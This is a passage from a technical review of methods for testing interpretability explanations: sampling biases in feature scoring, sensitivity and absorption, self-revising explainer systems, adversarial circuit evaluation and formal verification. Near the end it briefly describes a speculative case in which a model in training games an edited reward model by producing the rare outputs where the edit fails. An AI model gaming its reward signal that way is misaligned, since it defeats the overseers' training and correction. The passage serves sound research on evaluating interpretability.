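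Across the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a neuron that scored 0.95 was no more likely to have a high F1 than one that scored 0.8. The score may still be useful over its full range, because all 300 neurons came from the top of the scale, and restricting the range this way would shrink any correlation.

Top-and-random sampling should favour explanations with high recall, but Huang and colleagues found low recall. This is probably because they counted every activation above zero, whereas the original test examined mainly the strongest ones. They also gave equal weight to every phrase that GPT-3.5 listed, however rare it is in real text, so precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower than their figure of 0.64.

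### Why random inputs seldom expose the error

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, and its explanation fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 on which the feature is inactive. Recall is then 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If the feature has the same activation whenever it is active, the correlation over all million tokens is 0.71.

Suppose that a researcher tests the explanation on 25 top tokens and 25 random ones. All the top tokens fit the explanation, so only the random ones can reveal the error. Only one token in 1,000 does, so the chance of getting at least one among the 25 is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of tests, the explanation gets the same perfect score as a correct one. Even if the sample includes one such token, the correlation falls only to about 0.96.

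The researcher would need about 3,000 random tokens for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Five tokens chosen because they fit the explanation would give a 97% chance, since each has an even chance of being inactive. Huang and colleagues make the same argument using a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as active on both "2000" and "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", a sample of five random excerpts has about a 0.5% chance of including it.

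A larger top-and-random sample would not solve the problem. If top tokens always make up half of the sample, the correlation settles near 0.999 as the sample grows, because one wrong token in every 1,000 random ones barely affects it. The sample contains far more activations than errors, even though the two are equally common in real text.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general check on scoring methods. Their framework, NeuronEval, expresses 19 earlier evaluation methods as comparisons between two lists. One list contains the neuron's activations, and the other records which inputs fit the explanation. They tested 18 ways of comparing the lists, some of which use the same measure with different sampling rules.

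Each test starts from an explanation known or judged to be good and makes it worse. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list of inputs that fit the explanation, to imitate one that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than 90% of cases, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

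The real neurons came from image classifiers and GPT-2, in eight setups. The table shows the average share of cases in which each score fell.

| Score | Too narrow: detected | Too broad: detected | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
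| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half.

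Top-and-random sampling used 50 inputs, while the uniform version used the whole dataset, so the gap between the two correlations reflects sample size as well as the mix of active and inactive inputs. A uniform sample of 50 would do badly too, because it would often contain no active inputs.

The 60% average also combines very different results. Top-and-random correlation detected over-broad explanations 45% to 51% of the time in six of the eight setups, and 93% and 94% of the time in the other two. Those two used a dataset of bird photographs labelled with traits such as wing colour, and included only traits found in at least 5% of the images. By contrast, each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet covers 0.1% of its images.

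Rarity strongly affects the simulated results. The last column of the table below is the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of the wrongly added ones. This calculation alone almost reproduces the simulated results.

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | Too broad: detected in simulation | Chance of seeing an error in 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
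| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For real neurons, the detection rate levelled off near 50%, probably because their activations vary and random differences between samples lower the score about half the time. Rarity also explains why accuracy and AUROC fail. In the million-token example, the explanation is wrong about half of the tokens it fits, yet its accuracy is 99.9% and its AUROC is 0.9995, because the 998,000 tokens unrelated to the feature dominate both scores.

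Someone who overstates what a dog neuron does is more likely to say "animal" than "dogs and some arbitrary photographs", so adding random inputs may not imitate the errors in real explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an ImageNet classifier, replacing each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Correlation over the whole dataset detected 99.6% of these errors. Top-and-random correlation detected 70%, compared with 47% with random additions for the same neurons. The higher rate may be because some of the broader categories were much larger than the original classes.

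In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested top-and-random sampling on neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, whose meanings are known because each one stands for a class. They scored every pairing of neuron and class name, then measured how well each method ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. With only the 1,000 original classes, the full correlation and the top-and-random version both scored above 0.999. After the researchers added broader categories, and neurons to represent them, the full correlation scored 0.94 and the top-and-random version 0.44. So a top-and-random score is good evidence that an explanation names the right subject when competing explanations are about other things, but poor evidence that it has the right breadth.

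Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed both, but it became almost useless for ranking explanations when the researchers added 1 to every activation. This change didn't affect any of the other scores. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the average first.

### Weighting a sample back to the population

A researcher can include many active inputs and still estimate precision on ordinary text. To do this, the researcher divides the population into groups, called strata, samples from each, and weights each sampled input by the size of its stratum divided by the number of inputs drawn from that stratum. Importance sampling, described earlier, does the same with a separate weight for each input.

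In the million-token example, suppose 10,000 of the inactive tokens resemble active ones, for instance because they are the same words in other contexts. These include the 1,000 that wrongly fit the explanation. The researcher draws 50 tokens from each stratum.

| Stratum | Tokens | Drawn | Fit the explanation, on average | Weight | Weighted number that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
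| Inactive, similar to active | 10,000 | 50 | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other inactive | 989,000 | 50 | 0 | 19,780 | 0 |

Weighting changes the sample's precision from 50/55, or 91%, to 1,000/2,000, which is the correct 50%. Oikarinen and colleagues note that with this kind of correction, a test could favour highly activating inputs without failing the extra-labels test.

Weighting can't make up for cases that are missing from the sample. Suppose the researcher draws 25 active tokens and 25 from all 999,000 inactive ones, so that each inactive token has a weight of about 40,000. In 97.5% of samples, none of the inactive tokens fits the explanation, and the estimated precision is 100%. In most of the remaining samples, one inactive token fits, and the estimate drops to about 2%. The true precision is 50%, which this design almost never gives. The middle stratum in the table solves the problem by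 concentrating the errors in a group small enough to sample well.

Mistakes in judging which inputs fit the explanation can also distort the score. In Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourcing study, paid raters wrongly judged whether a concept was present 13% of the time. If they labelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for a class that appears in 50 of them, they would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. The raters' errors would then affect the calculated precision more than the neuron's behaviour would.

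The study addressed this by collecting several ratings and combining them with Bayes' rule, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. With a starting probability of 1% and an error rate of 13%, one "yes" raises the probability to 6%, and three "yes" ratings raise it to 75%. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), the final version of the study, used 180 images and three raters per neuron. The expected error was still 20% to 25% of the true correlation.

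### Hard negatives

The middle stratum in the example consists of hard negatives, which are inactive inputs chosen because they resemble active ones. For the "don't stop" neuron, they would include other sentences with the word "stop". They make a test harder because an explanation can't succeed on them by naming only the general subject.

The choice of inactive inputs can change the score greatly. In the million-token example, the over-broad explanation has an AUROC of 0.9995 against random inactive tokens, but only 0.5, no better than guessing, against the 1,000 inactive tokens that fit it. Neither number estimates precision on ordinary text. Together, they show that the explanation identifies the right subject but also covers inactive tokens on that subject.

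*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports both kinds of score, though its main subject is a flaw in how researchers judge SAEs. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. SAEs trained from different random starting points rebuild that direction from different features. When researchers rank features by how much damage ablating them does, these unstable features rank highest. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, a method they call bypass.

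To see whether bypass also made the top features easier to explain, they tested eight language models. For each SAE they took the 100 features whose ablation did the most damage and 100 random active ones. A language model explained each feature from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. A different language model then used the explanation to predict activity on passages from separate articles:

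- up to 50 passages that activate the feature, drawn from all four quarters of its range
- 50 random passages that do not
- up to 50 hard negatives, on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active

Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, alternated as explainer and judge. For the random features of ordinary SAEs, the average AUROC across the eight models was 0.79 against random passages and 0.68 against hard negatives when Qwen wrote the explanations, and 0.76 and 0.68 when Mistral wrote them. The score was lower against hard negatives for every model in both arrangements. Guessing gives 0.5, so 30% to 40% of the above-chance score against random passages came from rejecting passages that were easy to reject.

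The choice of negatives also affected how much bypass seemed to help. The table shows the AUROC for the top 100 features, using Mistral's explanations, in the five models where massive activations had distorted the ranking most.

| Model | Random passages: ordinary SAE | Random passages: bypass | Hard negatives: ordinary SAE | Hard negatives: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
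| Pythia-160M | 0.626 | 0.708 | 0.589 | 0.615 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.645 | 0.737 | 0.594 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |

Bypass raised the score against random passages in every model, by 0.08 on average. Against hard negatives, the average gain was 0.02, and two models showed none. When Qwen wrote the explanations, the gains were 0.20 against random passages and 0.14 against hard negatives, so a larger share of the gain remained. These results are strong evidence that bypass produces features with a recognisable subject in these models. Whether the explanations also distinguish those features from similar ones depends on which language model wrote them.

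Hard negatives reveal only the kinds of confusion that the selection rule covers. A feature for "stop" after "don't" may have no close neighbour that is active on other uses of "stop", in which case Delisle and Tan's rule would not catch an explanation that leaves out "don't". Similar directions don't guarantee confusing passages either. For the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B SAE in the table, the supposedly hard passages were easier to reject than the random ones. Choosing inactive passages that fit the written explanation would test for its errors more directly, but a corpus may contain very few such passages.

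## Searching for counterexamples

Researchers can write passages to expose errors in an explanation, or have a language model write them, instead of relying on a corpus. They can also run a circuit on a very large number of inputs and pick out the ones where it does worst. Both methods have found failures that were not visible in average scores. Neither shows how common the failures are, and when a search finds none, the researchers may have tried the wrong inputs.

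### Texts that should activate a feature

If every passage that activates a feature contains a harmful request, it is tempting to conclude that the feature detects harmful requests. But the feature might still be inactive on most of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test for this. They measure a feature's sensitivity, which is the share of new texts resembling its activating examples that activate it:

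1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten are top-activating examples, and five come from importance sampling by activation. Each passage includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. Show the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask it for ten new passages that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
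3. Run the new passages through the original model and count how many activate the feature.

If seven of the ten new passages activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. The test doesn't use a written explanation of the feature, so a poorly worded one can't cause a low score. In early trials, adding an automatically written explanation to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this happened because some explanations were too general.

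They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 features remained after filtering. Most of these had high sensitivity, and 1,347 of the 2,061 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, which means that a language model could predict their activity very well from explanations of them. But 82 of the 1,347, or 6%, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A feature can have a high interpretability score and low sensitivity if few of the inactive passages in the interpretability test resemble the active ones.

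With only ten texts per feature, some of these low scores will be due to chance. A feature that activates on 70% of such texts would still score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the 23 lowest scores, since even a feature that activates on half of such texts would score 0.2 or less only about 5% of the time.

Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 passages with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real activating passages. They rated all 16 passages written for other features as unrelated or weakly related.

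This is good evidence that most of the failures were genuine, although 24 real passages are too few for a precise comparison, and the true gap could be as large as 20 percentage points. At least one judge was also an author, but the blinding limits the bias this could introduce. Missing context may have caused some failures, because about 30% of the generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the feature, and these passages failed more often. It may explain three of the eight features that had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero.

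The filtering limits the result more. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens. They also excluded features if more than 10% of their examples no longer activated them when cut down to short passages. These filters removed about 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature SAE. The 6% figure therefore describes fairly common features that need little context, and it could be higher or lower for rare or context-dependent features.

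Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The decline persisted when the researchers changed the filter and when they corrected for how often features were active. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs. Larger SAEs usually reconstruct activations better and get higher interpretability scores, so a researcher who judged them on those measures alone would miss the decline in sensitivity.

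### Feature absorption

SAE training can itself cause low sensitivity, because it penalises the SAE for each active feature. Suppose a text about algebra ought to activate both a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature. The SAE can reduce the penalty by building the mathematics direction into the algebra feature and leaving the mathematics feature at zero. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Every passage that activates the mathematics feature will still be about mathematics, so its examples look convincing, but the feature is inactive wherever a more specific one has absorbed it.

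Chanin and colleagues also found partial absorption in simulated data whose true features they knew. In partial absorption, the general feature stays active, but only very weakly. This occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. Tian and colleagues' test counts any activation as a success, so it would not detect partial absorption.

The same penalty can also eliminate the specific features. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when an SAE does better to represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by a single shared direction. Let *k* be the number of family members present at once, *α* the size of each one's difference from the shared direction, and *λ* the penalty for each active feature. Separate features cost *kλ*. One shared feature costs *λ* plus a reconstruction error of *kα*², so it is cheaper when

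*λ* > *α*²*k* / (*k* − 1)

The threshold is 2*α*² for two members and falls towards *α*² as more are present. Zhang also calls this merger absorption, but it causes the opposite error in explanations. A researcher whose examples happened to show only apples would describe the shared feature too narrowly.

Low sensitivity alone does not establish absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined features that respond to words beginning with a particular letter. In one SAE, a feature for "st" was active instead of the feature for "s" on some words beginning with "st". But across SAEs, the rate at which letter features missed words had almost no correlation with the rate of absorption (0.15). To diagnose absorption, a researcher has to check whether a related feature is active on the texts that the original feature missed.

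The study also found that almost every one of 7,067 absorbing features overlapped with the general feature it replaced but covered inputs outside it, so these features were not simply special cases of the general ones. Each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the general feature's misses.

### Systems that revise their own explanations

A sensitivity test can show that a feature is unreliable but doesn't produce a better explanation. Some systems use a language model to both test and improve explanations. The language model proposes an explanation, writes inputs to test it, and revises it based on the resulting activations.

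In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known rules to test how well language models do this. Some functions imitate a neuron that responds to a topic, and others apply a factual relation, such as mapping a country to its capital. The model, which they call an interpretability agent, chooses inputs, sees only the outputs, and describes the function. To score a description of a topic or factual relation, an evaluator uses it to pick the matching example from three, so guessing succeeds a third of the time. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4, the best model they tried.

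| How GPT-4 got its inputs | Topics | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Chose them all itself | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Received ten examples and ran no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Received ten examples, then ran experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Only two of the ten examples matched the function, but they made a large difference for topics. Without them, agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had the examples, experiments didn't improve its descriptions of topics, but they did improve its descriptions of relations. This may be because some relations had exceptions that a few examples would not reveal, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

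Even so, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately when it chose its own inputs. In particular, it could miss small exceptions. In some numerical functions, the researchers replaced the outputs with noise for inputs in an interval 5 to 20 units wide, within a test range of 256. An agent that tried four random numbers from that range would have about an 18% chance of hitting an interval of average width. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and can test many more inputs, but to find such an exception they still need to try an input inside the interval.

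Schwettmann and colleagues knew when an agent had missed an exception because they had planted it. With a real feature, nobody knows in advance which exceptions exist. A search that finds no counterexample is therefore much better evidence for the claim if the same method has reliably found planted counterexamples of similar size.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to SAE features. The system gives GPT-5 ten top-activating examples and has it propose four explanations. For each explanation, GPT-5 writes a sentence that should activate the feature and receives the actual activation. It then accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries a different sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted explanations, which may describe unrelated meanings of the same feature.

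Neuronpedia described a feature in Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, as responding to English negative contractions. The system found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so it narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest original example. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, it rose from 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on other passages, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same examples, so the gains probably came from the testing. But the study covered only ten features per layer, too few to compare layers reliably.

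*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses test results to train the model that writes explanations. The explainer proposes six explanations for each feature, and another model writes four short texts for each explanation. An explanation's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the best-scoring explanation and less likely to write a plausible one with a lower score. After two rounds of training, it can explain a new feature from the feature's direction without running more tests.

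He and colleagues tested the trained explainer on 300 new features in each of six layers, two from each of three models. Its generative accuracy averaged 49%, compared with 27% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 43% for explanations on the same site by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also asked three people to use an explanation to pick which of two similar texts activated a feature. On average, people chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features with the trained explainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the default ones. Guessing would give 25.

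### Why generated texts favour narrow explanations

These systems test an explanation mainly on texts written to fit it, so, like Wason's students, they are unlikely to detect that it is too narrow. If a system also selects explanations by their results on these tests, it will tend to select narrow ones.

Suppose a feature is active on the names of all programming languages but responds most strongly to Dart. "Names of programming languages" is the correct explanation, but perhaps only four of ten sentences written from it will reach half of the feature's maximum activation, while all ten written from "the Dart language" might. The narrow explanation would then have a generative accuracy of 100% and the correct one 40%, even though the narrow one misses almost everything that activates the feature.

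The scoring rules strengthen this preference. When a rule requires half of the maximum activation, weaker responses count as failures. SAEExplainer's training keeps only the highest activation from four texts, so an explanation needs only one text that produces a strong activation.

An example from He and colleagues, using Gemma 2 9B, shows how hard such a result is to interpret. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature was that it responds to coding syntax and web development, but a text written from that explanation did not activate it. The trained explainer's explanation named Dart, two of Dart's code libraries and several related programming terms. A text containing these terms produced an activation of 135.5, well above the maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. This is strong evidence that Dart code triggers the feature and that Neuronpedia's explanation is too broad, but it doesn't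 show whether the feature also responds to other languages.

There is some direct evidence that selecting for activation narrows explanations. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate explanations per feature from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the explanations scored lower on whether they matched the text the model produces when researchers artificially strengthen the feature. The team attributed the lower score to explanations becoming too narrow in meaning, and settled on six candidates as a compromise.

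Han and colleagues' predictive accuracy is a better check for this problem because its passages come from high, medium and low activation levels, whatever the explanation says. It improved much less than generative accuracy did, so part of the gain in generative accuracy may reflect explanations that concentrate on strong triggers, though predictive accuracy did not fall in any layer.

Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test has a related limitation, even though it doesn't use a written explanation. It calls for texts no more varied than the examples, and 10 of the 15 examples are top-activating. A high score therefore shows only that a feature responds reliably to texts like its strongest examples.

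A search can find both kinds of error only if it includes texts that the explanation excludes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes such a search for features that supposedly detect reasoning. A language model first suggests a pattern of wording or structure that the feature might be detecting instead. It then writes texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrases reasoning passages that activate the feature, keeping the argument but changing the vocabulary and style. If the texts without reasoning activate the feature and the paraphrases don't, the feature probably responds to the wording.

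Sampling from the whole activation range is a simpler check for narrowness. For the "can't" feature, it would show whether the activating passages all contain "can't".

### The worst inputs for a circuit

Researchers can search for counterexamples to a circuit without writing new inputs, because the full network provides the correct answer for any input. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits:

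- The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, described earlier.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94.
- The docstring circuit, in a small four-layer model. It predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

To run a circuit on its own, they replaced the signals along every connection outside it with those that the network produces on another input, called the patch input. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions differed from the full network's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

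*D* = Σ *M*(*t*) ln[*M*(*t*) / *C*(*t*)]

Here, *M*(*t*) and *C*(*t*) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to the token *t*, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the model is certain of a token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives it a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 5.15 means a probability of 0.6%.

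For each circuit, the tests covered a million pairs, made by combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 patch inputs. They also covered a million pairs matched as in earlier work on these circuits. In the indirect-object task, for example, the two sentences in a matched pair mention the same place and object and differ only in the names.

| Circuit | Freely mixed pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Worst | Matched pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
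|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With mixed pairs, the indirect-object circuit's output was far from the full model's, even on average. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the circuit preserved 87% of the correct name's lead over the other name. They used a different kind of ablation and compared only the two names, whereas KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of "them", "her" and every other token.

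The worst cases for this circuit often involved romantic objects. Of the ten worst pairs, four had someone giving a kiss, two had someone giving a necklace, and the other four, including the single worst, involved a basketball. Ten pairs alone would be weak evidence for a pattern, especially since all four kiss pairs shared the same sentence about a kiss. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped the full million pairs by object, "kiss" and "necklace" had especially high divergences in the worst cases, as did some other combinations of object and place.

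The full model still predicted the right name in all ten pairs, while the circuit usually preferred "them". Something outside the circuit must therefore help the model with these sentences. The researchers suggest that some components become active only in romantic contexts, but did not identify any. Wang and colleagues' three-step procedure does not mention the object, so it gives no reason to expect this failure.

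For the docstring circuit, the patch input seemed to matter most. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same patch input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" even though the word wasn't in the input being tested. Components outside the circuit evidently carried enough information to override it.

The greater-than circuit held up better. In all ten of its worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top prediction was the same as the model's. The failures occurred when the input had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, and the patch input had a year ending in 01, which allows almost any. Some divergence is unsurprising in that case and doesn't suggest that the circuit is missing an important component. With matched pairs, the worst divergence was only 0.60.

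### A bound for all but the worst few per cent

The worst result in a sample can only stay the same or get worse as the sample grows, and it doesn't show how often the circuit performs badly. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the ranked results to derive an upper bound for a high percentile.

Let *x* be the true 99th percentile of the divergence, so that a randomly drawn input falls below it with probability *p* = 0.99. The researcher draws *n* independent inputs, ranks their divergences from lowest to highest, and chooses the one at position *m* = ⌈(*p* + *ε*)*n*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The margin *ε* moves the choice slightly up the ranking, so that the chosen value is likely to be at least *x*. It can be too low only if *m* or more of the sampled inputs fall below *x*. The number that do so, *Y*, follows a binomial distribution, so

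Pr(the bound is correct) = Pr(*Y* ≤ *m* − 1), where *Y* ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*)

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution of divergences. With *p* = 0.99, *ε* = 0.005 and 95% confidence, a researcher needs 1,049 inputs, and the bound is the sixth highest divergence. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler but cruder formula, would require 59,915 inputs for the same guarantee.

The million mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 patch inputs, so they are not independent draws. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which gives 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin.

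Such a bound still allows any behaviour on the remaining 1% of inputs. It also applies only to inputs from the generator that produced the sample, and the generator for the indirect-object sentences used just eight objects.

### Proving that a region contains no counterexample

For some small networks, researchers can rule out all counterexamples within a defined region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with neural network verification, which calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for every input in a continuous range.

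One way to test a circuit is to start with an image and consider every image whose pixel values differ from it by no more than a small amount. The circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output for all of these images. Proving this involves joining the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier then checks whether any of these images could make the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

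Hadad and colleagues' algorithm for finding a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, putting it back if the remaining circuit fails a test. They ran the algorithm with two versions of the test. One checked the tolerance only on sampled images, and the other required proof for the whole neighbourhood. They then measured how many of the circuits found by sampling were robust.

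| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size: sampled | Average size: proved | Average time: sampled | Average time: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

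Every circuit found with proof was robust, because the algorithm accepted only robust circuits. These circuits needed only a few more components, but took thousands of times longer to find. So most circuits that matched the network on the sampled images had counterexamples very close to those images, and adding a few components usually removed them.

The researchers also proved a guarantee about ablation. A circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within tolerance no matter which activations from a region of inputs the excluded components are given. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting excluded activations to zero or to their average met this standard. The guarantee addresses the problem that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found with the docstring circuit, where one patch input caused most of the worst failures.

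A proof covers every input in its region, including those too rare to sample, but the region is small and contains slightly altered versions of particular photographs, not new photographs of the same kind of object. Sampling can draw from the whole range of inputs that a generator produces, but it can miss rare failures.

Verification is also impractical for today's large models, and the experiments used only small image classifiers. It is harder to apply to language because changing a pixel value slightly gives another valid image, whereas there are no intermediate words between "drink" and "kiss". A verifier could cover a range of the numbers that represent words inside the model, but most of those numbers would not correspond to any sentence.

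### When a rare failure counts against a claim

One objection to these searches is that they are bound to find something, because any simple description of a complicated network will fail somewhere. The worst of a million cases may never occur in practice, and a text written to trigger a feature may be unlike anything that people write. For a feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles, one of SAEExplainer's test texts lists three invented films with that word in their titles. It produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest in Neuronpedia's records. This result shows that the feature can respond to such a list, but not how it usually behaves.

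Whether this objection succeeds depends on which inputs the claim covers. One clear harmful request that leaves a feature inactive refutes the claim that the feature is active on every harmful request. A single failure hardly matters if the claim is that the feature is active on 95% of the harmful requests in ordinary conversations, and the researcher has to estimate the failure rate instead. Researchers can't estimate that rate from the failures found by a search, because the search selected them for being failures. But those failures can suggest a category, such as requests phrased as fiction, to count in a fresh random sample.

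The objection is weak for the romantic objects. "Kiss" and "necklace" were two of the eight objects in the standard set of test sentences, so about a quarter of the sentences contained one of them. Those sentences are common and natural inputs for the task the circuit is supposed to explain.

This objection is stronger for the mixed pairs, because an ablation that changes the place and object as well as the names is harsher than the one used to find the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation doesn't involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. This is a fair test of the claim that the circuit contains everything the model needs for the task. A more modest claim, that the circuit reproduces the model when only the names change, is compatible with the high divergences on mixed pairs. But the divergences on matched pairs, which averaged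 0.59 and reached 8.83, still need an explanation. In the worst matched cases, the circuit often predicted the giver's name with high confidence, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent.

Rare failures still matter if something in the system's environment will search for them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a speculative example involving a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. Suppose researchers use a circuit to edit the reward model so that it better reflects human values. The model in training earns more reward by finding outputs on which the edit fails, so it may produce them often even if they are very rare in ordinary text. A random sample of ordinary text would then greatly underestimate the failure rate, because the relevant population is whatever the training process produces.

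## Counterfactual pairs in causal tests

To find out whether a network uses the information in a component, researchers change the component's activation and see how the output changes. They usually take the new activation from the same network's run on a second input. The two inputs, called a counterfactual pair, differ in one chosen respect, such as which of two names is repeated. The experiment can detect only components that respond to that difference, so a component can look essential with one pair and irrelevant with another.

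### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The researcher stores its activations.
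2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored one.

If the third run favours "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents the method to non-experts, notes that researchers normally repeat the test for many layers, word positions and pairs of prompts.

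The result is usually a normalised recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" before the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the corrupted run's logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

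Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because a probability can't fall below zero. In one of their tests on the indirect-object task, the corrupted sentence left the original answer with a probability of only 0.0005. A head that works against that answer could hardly lower the probability further, so Zhang and Nanda found two such heads using logit differences but not using probabilities.

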